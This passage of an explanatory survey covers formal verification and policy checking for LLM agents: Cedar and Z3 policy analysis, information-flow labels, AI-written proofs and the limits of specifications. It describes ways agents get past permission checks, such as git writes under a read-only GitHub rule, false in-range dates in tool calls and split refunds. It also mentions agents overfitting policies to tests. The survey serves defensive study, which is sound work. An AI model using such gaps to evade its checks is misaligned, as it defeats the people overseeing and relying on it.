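A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for such values. It extends the satisfiability solvers behind Carr and colleagues' shields to formulas about numbers, text and other kinds of data. The new policy requires q to be at least 50, and the old policy refused orders that large only if L was true. When L is true, the new policy also requires q to be at most 200. The solutions are therefore the limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units, 151 order sizes that the old policy blocked. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives one of them as a counterexample, which in AWS's example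 is an order of 73 units.

Swapping the two policies gives the opposite query, old(q, L) ∧ ¬new(q, L). It has no solution, because an order that the old policy allowed contains no limited editions, and the new policy's exception applies only to those. The answer "unsatisfiable" proves this for orders of every size, which no amount of testing could do. AWS's tool, Cedar Analysis, reports the combined result as "more permissive".

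In this query the old policy serves as the specification, so nobody has to define a safe discount. This avoids one of the main obstacles to verifying LLM agents, which is that the rules are hard to write down, but the query won't catch mistakes already in the old policy. CNCF's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* describes a similar convenience in Zelkova, Amazon's tool for analysing access policies for its cloud, where users state the property to be checked in the policy language itself.

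Queries that compare two versions of a policy are older than LLM agents. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* calls them "change-impact queries" and runs one on two versions of a conference's reviewing policy. The tool finds that a person assigned to review a paper despite a conflict of interest can read it under one version but not the other.

For agents that propose their own policy changes, OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* compares the proposed policy with a maximum that a security team has approved, instead of with the old policy. It uses Z3, the solver Google also uses for its policies, to search for a request that the proposed policy allows but the maximum does not. A request consists of a program, a host, a port, a network layer, a method such as GET or POST, and a path.

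This was a feasibility study, and its prover did not yet model some parts of OpenShell's policies, including deny rules and controls on individual tools. A proposal can also stay under the maximum and still be too broad. An agent that was refused one file might propose access to every path on the server, which the maximum may well permit. OpenShell's developers therefore also want to check whether a proposal is narrow enough for the request that prompted it. The prover can work out what new authority a proposal grants, but under OpenShell's design, how serious that is depends on the context, since posting to GitHub, for example, may be a coding agent's intended job.

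### What companies offer for agents in 2026

AWS announced its agent policies on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a policy permits it. The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. Cedar has no loops, and its decisions cannot depend on earlier requests. These restrictions make policies easy to analyse and fast to evaluate. AWS says that evaluation time grows only linearly in common cases.

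AWS used the proof checker Lean to prove that Cedar Analysis itself is sound and complete. Completeness, as AWS explains, means that whenever the tool reports a violation, a violating request exists. Most of the methods in the earlier sections had to accept false alarms in return for soundness.

Administrators can describe a policy in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. The analysis checks for signs of a bad translation, such as a refund rule that never applies because it requires the customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It is better at catching contradictions than misunderstandings. If the administrator wanted to allow refunds up to $100 and the translation allows $1,000, the policy contains no contradiction for the analysis to find.

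Amazon's figures suggest that query volume is no obstacle. The company said in 2022 that Zelkova had gone from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. Those calls concerned access to cloud resources in general and predate the agent policies, so the figure shows that the technique can run at scale but not how often it protects an agent.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. In August, Google released a Z3-based prover for policies in its Common Expression Language, partly because AI agents now write such policies and may fit them too closely to the available tests (*Securing the agentic era*, 2026). Microsoft runs an agent for maintaining cloud services, and its developers moved control out of the model and into the surrounding software (Jaloza, *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, 2026). NVIDIA decided in November to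 adopt Cedar, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always find the answer (Raman, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, 2026).

AWS followed in December with Greenlight, which is still in preview. It turns a company's procedures into fixed rules and looks for gaps and conflicts between them. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), these include combinations of access that would let an agent do something unintended.

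### How a correct policy can miss

Such combinations are a real problem. OpenShell's developers give the example of a policy meant to provide read-only access to GitHub. The policy blocks every method that writes through GitHub's API. But the sandbox also lets git connect to GitHub, and git uses its own protocol inside the encrypted connection, where the rules about methods don't apply. If the agent's credentials permit writing, it can still upload code. Each layer works as designed, so a prover finds the hole only if its model includes both layers and what git can do.

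A subtler problem is that the model itself supplies some of the facts a policy checks. In AWS's discount policy, the customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token that the language model cannot alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call. AWS points out that the gateway rejects values outside the permitted range, but a false value within the range passes. One of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which the model also supplies in its tool call. An agent that enters last week's date for a two-year-old order satisfies the policy. To prevent this, the refund tool would have to look up the order date itself.

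The restriction that makes Cedar easy to analyse also prevents its policies from tracking totals across requests. Cedar evaluates each refund separately, so under a policy that permits refunds under $500, an agent can pay out $2,000 in five instalments of $400. To stop this, another component has to keep a running total and pass it to the policy with each request. Raman's plans for OpenShell include policies about the order of events, which runtime monitors such as Agent-C already enforce.

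Scripts remain the hardest case, as they were for shields. Some security researchers want to make whoever writes a script responsible for making it verifiable. In their scheme, one AI component writes code for a task, and a second, deliberately simple one runs the code only if it can prove that the code obeys a set of written rules. The scheme gets useful work done only if the first component cooperates by writing code with enough structure and documentation to support a proof.

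### Following the information

Checking permissions one request at a time also misses harms that come from combining harmless requests. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob the reason, which discloses the treatment even though the agent was allowed to read the calendar and email Bob.

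To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt a method of hazard analysis from aviation and other high-risk industries:

1. List everyone the agent affects, here the user and the other people invited to events.
2. Write down what each of them values, such as privacy or prompt notice of changes.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss and work out which behaviour of the agent could cause it.
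4. Turn the important losses into requirements, and the requirements into rules that software can enforce on tool calls and data.

For the calendar agent, this produces two rules. The first is that event details, and anything derived from them, must not be shared with people who are not attending. The second is that the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. A developer can then block some flows of information, require others, allow others without asking the user, and have the user confirm doubtful ones.

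The first rule needs labels on data, such as the set of people who may read each piece of text. The treatment has the label {user} and the meeting has {user, Bob}. Text that depends on both may go only to people in both sets, which leaves the user. Since the language model reads its whole context before writing, everything it writes after seeing the treatment gets the label {user}, and the software blocks any email to Bob. The block works however the email is worded, even if it contains only a hint that no filter would recognise.

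It also blocks "our meeting has moved to 3 PM". Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that forbids all emails once the agent has listed the events. Combined with the second rule, this would prevent the agent from moving meetings, because it has to list the events to find a clash and then could not send the required email.

A better design hides the unrelated events before the model writes the email, so that the text depends only on the meeting. The meeting's new time still depends on the private appointment, because the agent chose it to avoid the clash, so someone has to decide that Bob may learn that much.

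Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that has only optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring three labels for each tool: what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and how far to trust its output. That is realistic for a company's own tools, but on an open market, a provider could mislabel a tool by accident or on purpose, and the guarantee would then depend on a false label.

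Their evidence so far comes from a formal model of the labelled tools, not a running agent. A program called Alloy searched all runs of the model up to a fixed size. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed useful runs, such as moving an event and notifying the attendees. The result doesn't extend to longer runs without a further argument, like the induction over the thousand files.

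*Tether* (2026) extends labels to the command line. It runs commands in a sandbox, tracks processes, files and network calls to infer what each command did, and then applies a policy engine. The policy engine has machine-checked proofs, but the sandbox is not proved correct and is instead tested by fuzzing, which means running it on large numbers of generated inputs.

### An email to an approved address

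An office agent's policy might let it email only addresses on an approved list, and a solver can prove that no request to any other address gets through. But the agent could still be fooled by a forged message saying that a supplier has changed banks. It might then email the accounts department, which is on the list, and ask them to use the new account number, leading a clerk to pay the next invoice to a fraudster.

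No request broke the policy, and the proof is still correct. A company could write a rule against this particular fraud, such as requiring any account number in an email to match the supplier database, but most of what an email can contain has no database to check it against. An accurate message can still be foolish, such as one telling a customer about a delay the company could have fixed within the hour. The security researchers who proposed the boring checker treat harmlessness and usefulness as conditions a program evaluates, but concede that no algorithm can define a correct or useful answer in general.

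*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* raises a broader doubt, arguing that if it were remotely practical to prove that physical systems cannot cause harm, real examples would come to mind. Yet no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash. Permission proofs are practical because they prove properties of requests and leave people to judge which requests lead to harm, so they don't refute this argument.

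How much that matters depends on which mistakes the agent makes. When launching Greenlight, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a success rate of about 35% after 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 37% if errors are independent. But a policy can stop only the errors that break a written rule. If one in ten errors does, and the agent recovers from every block, success rises to only 41%. If nine in ten do, it rises to 90%. An agent that issues refunds through a narrow tool may be close to the 90% case, while one that writes reports and emails is probably closer to the 41% case.

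Among the methods covered so far, permission checking has the strongest case for working at deployment scale. It is commercially available, works with any language model, and with a sandbox extends to agents that have a command line. Monitors with exact rules are also candidates, because they follow long runs with little computation and can enforce an order of events that Cedar cannot express.

A policy can also limit some of the harder harms, even when it cannot detect them. If each refund must be under $500 and a reliable counter allows twenty a day, the shop will lose less than $10,000 a day in refunds, however poor the agent's judgement. The accounts department's payments could have a similar limit, but the email that prompted them has no natural unit to cap, and one email was enough to prompt the payments.

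## If AI can write the proofs, what still limits the guarantees?

A checkpoint that limits an agent's requests is a program, so a bug in it could let a forbidden request through. Proofs that rule out such bugs used to be too expensive for almost all software. The best-known exception is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof shows that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that experts had to work on the specification for years before any proof was worth having.

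Language models are well suited to writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Within a year, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both used AI to prove security properties of widely used software.

### No crash on any input

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort.

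The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by fuzzing. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes a string of bytes to the library, and 239 of these tests became statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof must show that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share.

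Choosing this property avoided most of the work of writing a specification, because "does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet reader, and the fuzz tests already existed.

Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks using Rocq, a program whose small core, the kernel, checks every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the same total, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) refers to a billion lines. The length matters little to users because nobody has to read the proofs.

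According to OpenNET, the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for them. Where a library needed a patch, the proof covers the patched version, so anyone still running the old one has no guarantee. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

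The proofs apply to a model of a computer in which each program runs on a RISC-V processor as a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them at run time, so the proofs don't cover the code that runs on an ordinary laptop.

Another part of the project needed testing as well as proof. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not establish that this account was right about CPython, so both interpreters also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. Their results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

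### From crashes to secrets

In November, Google DeepMind tried to verify a harder kind of property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) verified security properties of the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

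Someone had to define what an attacker can do and what must stay secret, because "does not crash" was no help here. A person guided an AI agent in writing these definitions. Other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without human help, and the proof checker Lean accepted them. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor. A mistake in any of these lines could undermine the result.

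The Signal proofs are also limited to a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

### What people still have to trust

A proof checker is itself a program, and Lean had a bug that could have let it accept a false theorem. The risk is small, but a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof is more likely than a human mathematician to come across such a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

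Errors can also be in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. Proofs about compiled programs reduce this problem because they cover everything in the compiled file, and they also remove the need to trust the compiler.

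The proofs still need a model of the processor and the operating system. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have started this work for x86, the processor type in most laptops and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about complete runs of one program. The proof assumes, among other things, one particular CPU, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The C library is a large part of the difficulty, since its x86 routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while the routine in the RISC-V proofs has 14.

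Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved and the parts they trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". That would have helped with SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Its developers had announced that its core components were formally verified. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) had to explain what the proofs covered in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*.

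For LLM agents, the most useful thing to verify is probably the software around them. Permission proofs assume that the checkpoint applies its policy correctly, and AI can now help prove that its code does. Excluding threads would leave a serious gap, though, because a gateway that serves many agents usually handles several requests at once. One thread might check a refund while another changes the order being refunded.

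### Customers have no instruction set

A processor's manual states exactly what every instruction does. The manual and the program together determine the next state, or all the possible next states if the input is unknown. The transition rules for software therefore exist before anyone attempts a proof, and Claude only had to find the proofs. No manual gives such rules for customers, websites or markets.

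AI can fill this gap with assumptions, and the proofs will then be valid. Suppose an agent sets the price of a product anywhere from $10 to $20. Its designers assume that at a price of p dollars, the shop sells 1500 − 50p units a week. The rule is that weekly revenue must never fall below $10,000. The proof takes one line:

p(1500 − 50p) − 10,000 = 50(p − 10)(20 − p) ≥ 0 for every p from 10 to 20.

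Now suppose a competitor starts undercutting the shop whenever the shop charges more than $12, and takes half its customers. At $15, the shop sells 375 units instead of 750 and earns $5,625. Lean would still accept the proof, because the algebra is still correct. If AI made proofs easier to write, the designers could check a thousand pricing rules instead of one, but every proof would rely on the same mistaken assumption about demand.

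More data might improve the demand formula, but errors in estimated models grow with the horizon. The competitor may also be responding to the agent's prices, in which case past sales don't show how it will respond to the next price.

### A valid rule that lets the wrong refund through

Even with a perfect model, someone has to state what the agent must not do. "Never enter lava" takes one line, but a company's refund policy may run to several pages, with exceptions for damaged goods, gift cards and loyal customers. A program that breaks such a policy usually doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs like this, which violate the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

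Take one sentence from an invented policy: "The agent must not pay a refund until a manager approves it." A direct translation into temporal logic is

¬pay U approve,

where U means "until". The formula is well-formed and reads almost exactly like the sentence, but it is wrong in two ways. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, so a customer who asks a question and leaves would cause a violation. The formula also places no restriction on anything after the first approval, so one approved refund lets the agent pay any number of others.

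A better version applies to each order i separately and allows for sessions without a refund:

G ¬payᵢ ∨ (¬payᵢ U approveᵢ).

| Session | What the company wants | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks a question and leaves | allowed | violated | satisfied |
| Manager approves order 17, agent pays it | allowed | satisfied | satisfied |
| Agent pays order 17, no approval | forbidden | violated | violated |
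| Manager approves order 17, agent pays 17 and 18 | forbidden | satisfied | violated |
| Manager approves order 17, agent pays it twice | forbidden | satisfied | satisfied |

The second formula still allows a double payment. A further rule, G(payᵢ → X G ¬payᵢ), forbids a second payment for the same order. None of the rules so far cover the amount, or what happens if the manager withdraws the approval.

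Even if an AI system proved that the shop's software enforces the first formula, the agent could still pay order 18 without approval. A table like this is a practical way to find the mistake, because a manager who can't read temporal logic can fill in the second column. But it catches only mistakes that show up in the listed sessions, and somebody had to think of including the double payment.

### How often do language models get the rule wrong?

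Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured such errors with a benchmark called Planetarium. A language model translates a description of a planning problem into PDDL, a formal language that planning programs can read. Two PDDL texts can name or order things differently and still describe the same problem, so Planetarium uses an algorithm to test whether the model's output is equivalent to a reference text, rather than comparing them word for word.

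GPT-4o's translations were well-formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in only 24.8%. If the task is to put block A on block B, a translation that puts B on A is still well-formed. A planner will then find a valid plan for the wrong goal.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. By 2026, even small open-weight models could formalise standard planning puzzles with 98% to 100% accuracy, though not by writing PDDL directly. Unfamiliar problems are still hard. *ALPSBench* (2026) tests models on 24 newly invented planning domains and requires them to write each domain's rules. It reports that nine recent models usually produced valid PDDL and executable plans, but that few of the plans passed validation.

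Tolmach and Klaus collected similar results from other formal languages. TLA+, in the last row below, is a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once.

| Translation task | Accepted by the software | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems into PDDL (GPT-4o, 2024) | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Graduate-level mathematics into Lean (an AI agent, 2026) | 89.5% | 60.5% |
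| Code of real systems into TLA+ (frontier models, 2026) | nearly 100% | about 46% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend, but in every row the software accepted far more translations than were correct. In one of the TLA+ cases, researchers asked Claude to describe how the program Etcd implements a well-known algorithm. Claude mostly reproduced the description in the algorithm's original paper, and its answer passed every check despite having little to do with Etcd.

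Some wrong translations make false statements provable. One benchmark included the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A model trained to translate into Lean turned the step into a theorem about natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem has no cases to cover and is trivially true. Tolmach and Klaus report that all the specially trained translators in that study silently corrected false statements in this way, and that those best at translating correct statements did so most.

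The same could happen with a contradictory refund policy. If one page promises a refund within 30 days and another within 14, a helpful translator may pick one of the two without telling anyone, and all the later proofs will be about that number.

Feedback from software helps with only part of this. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planning program to send feedback to the model. A planner can report that a problem is malformed or has no solution, but it can't detect a goal that is solvable but wrong. A second language model can compare the rule with the original text, but in a study of AI-written specifications for the Rust programming language, models used this way missed a quarter of the failures.

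Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for LLM agents, and the software proofs of 2026 are consistent with this. The most successful ones started from something precise that already existed, such as a fuzz test or the published standard for zlib's file format. A shop that deploys an agent has instead its written policy and the habits of its staff, which may disagree.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

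A group of researchers has proposed to make world models and specifications the foundation of AI safety in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
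- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model. This can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The shield for the lava grid has all three components, though the proposal is meant for far more capable systems. The definition also allows a set of world models instead of one. If nobody knows exactly how slippery the ice is, the set could contain every grid with a slide rate of up to 15%. The risk on b2, where two slides in a row are fatal, is then at most 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% in every grid in the set.

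AI-written proofs mostly improve the verifier, and a simple calculation shows how little that can achieve alone. Let p be the proved limit on the risk in every world model in the set, and let q be the probability that the real world behaves like none of them. In the worst case, a violation is certain whenever the models are wrong, so

true risk ≤ (1 − q)p + q.

With q = 5% and p = 1%, the limit is 5.95%. If a much better proof reduces p to one in a million, the limit is still just over 5%. Lowering it further means reducing q, which no proof checker can calculate because q depends on how the model relates to the world.

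Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, also from 2024, criticizes the proposal on this point. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people most are physical and involve systems too complex to model well, such as the human body. A proof about the physical world also needs precise measurements of the starting conditions, which are hard to get. Others can't easily rely on a proof about a deployed device, because they would have to inspect the device to know that it matches the proof.

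The objection about starting conditions is the easiest to answer. A verifier doesn't need the exact starting state if it can cover a range of states, as the control tools at ARCH-COMP do. For a difficult system such as the pole on the cart, though, that range may have to be very small.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar answer on complexity. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI system will operate. A proof that a drone stays inside a fenced area needs the drone's maximum speed and braking distance, but not a model of how the drone could injure someone. This answer is good when a simple barrier prevents the harm, but much weaker for an agent whose job is to persuade or advise people, because the specification is then about effects on people.

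Dickson's point about inspection is weaker for software than for drones, since two drones from the same factory may have different wiring faults. With software, anyone can compare their copy of a program, bit by bit, with the one in the proof and run the checker again.

Dickson also doubted that AI would greatly improve the models behind such proofs before it was too late. The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are strong evidence that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but both projects modelled processors, whose behaviour engineers had already specified. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can model a hospital or a market. A better test would have an AI system write a model of one of these settings, fix its predictions in advance, and count how often actual outcomes fall outside them. That would give at least a rough estimate of q.

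The best-funded attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it around the same three components. The plan was for AI to help experts write the world models and specifications, and for a verified "gatekeeper" to control what a more capable AI system may do. Its intended uses included running electricity grids, a sensible place to start because engineers already have equations for a grid and can state in numbers what counts as a failure.
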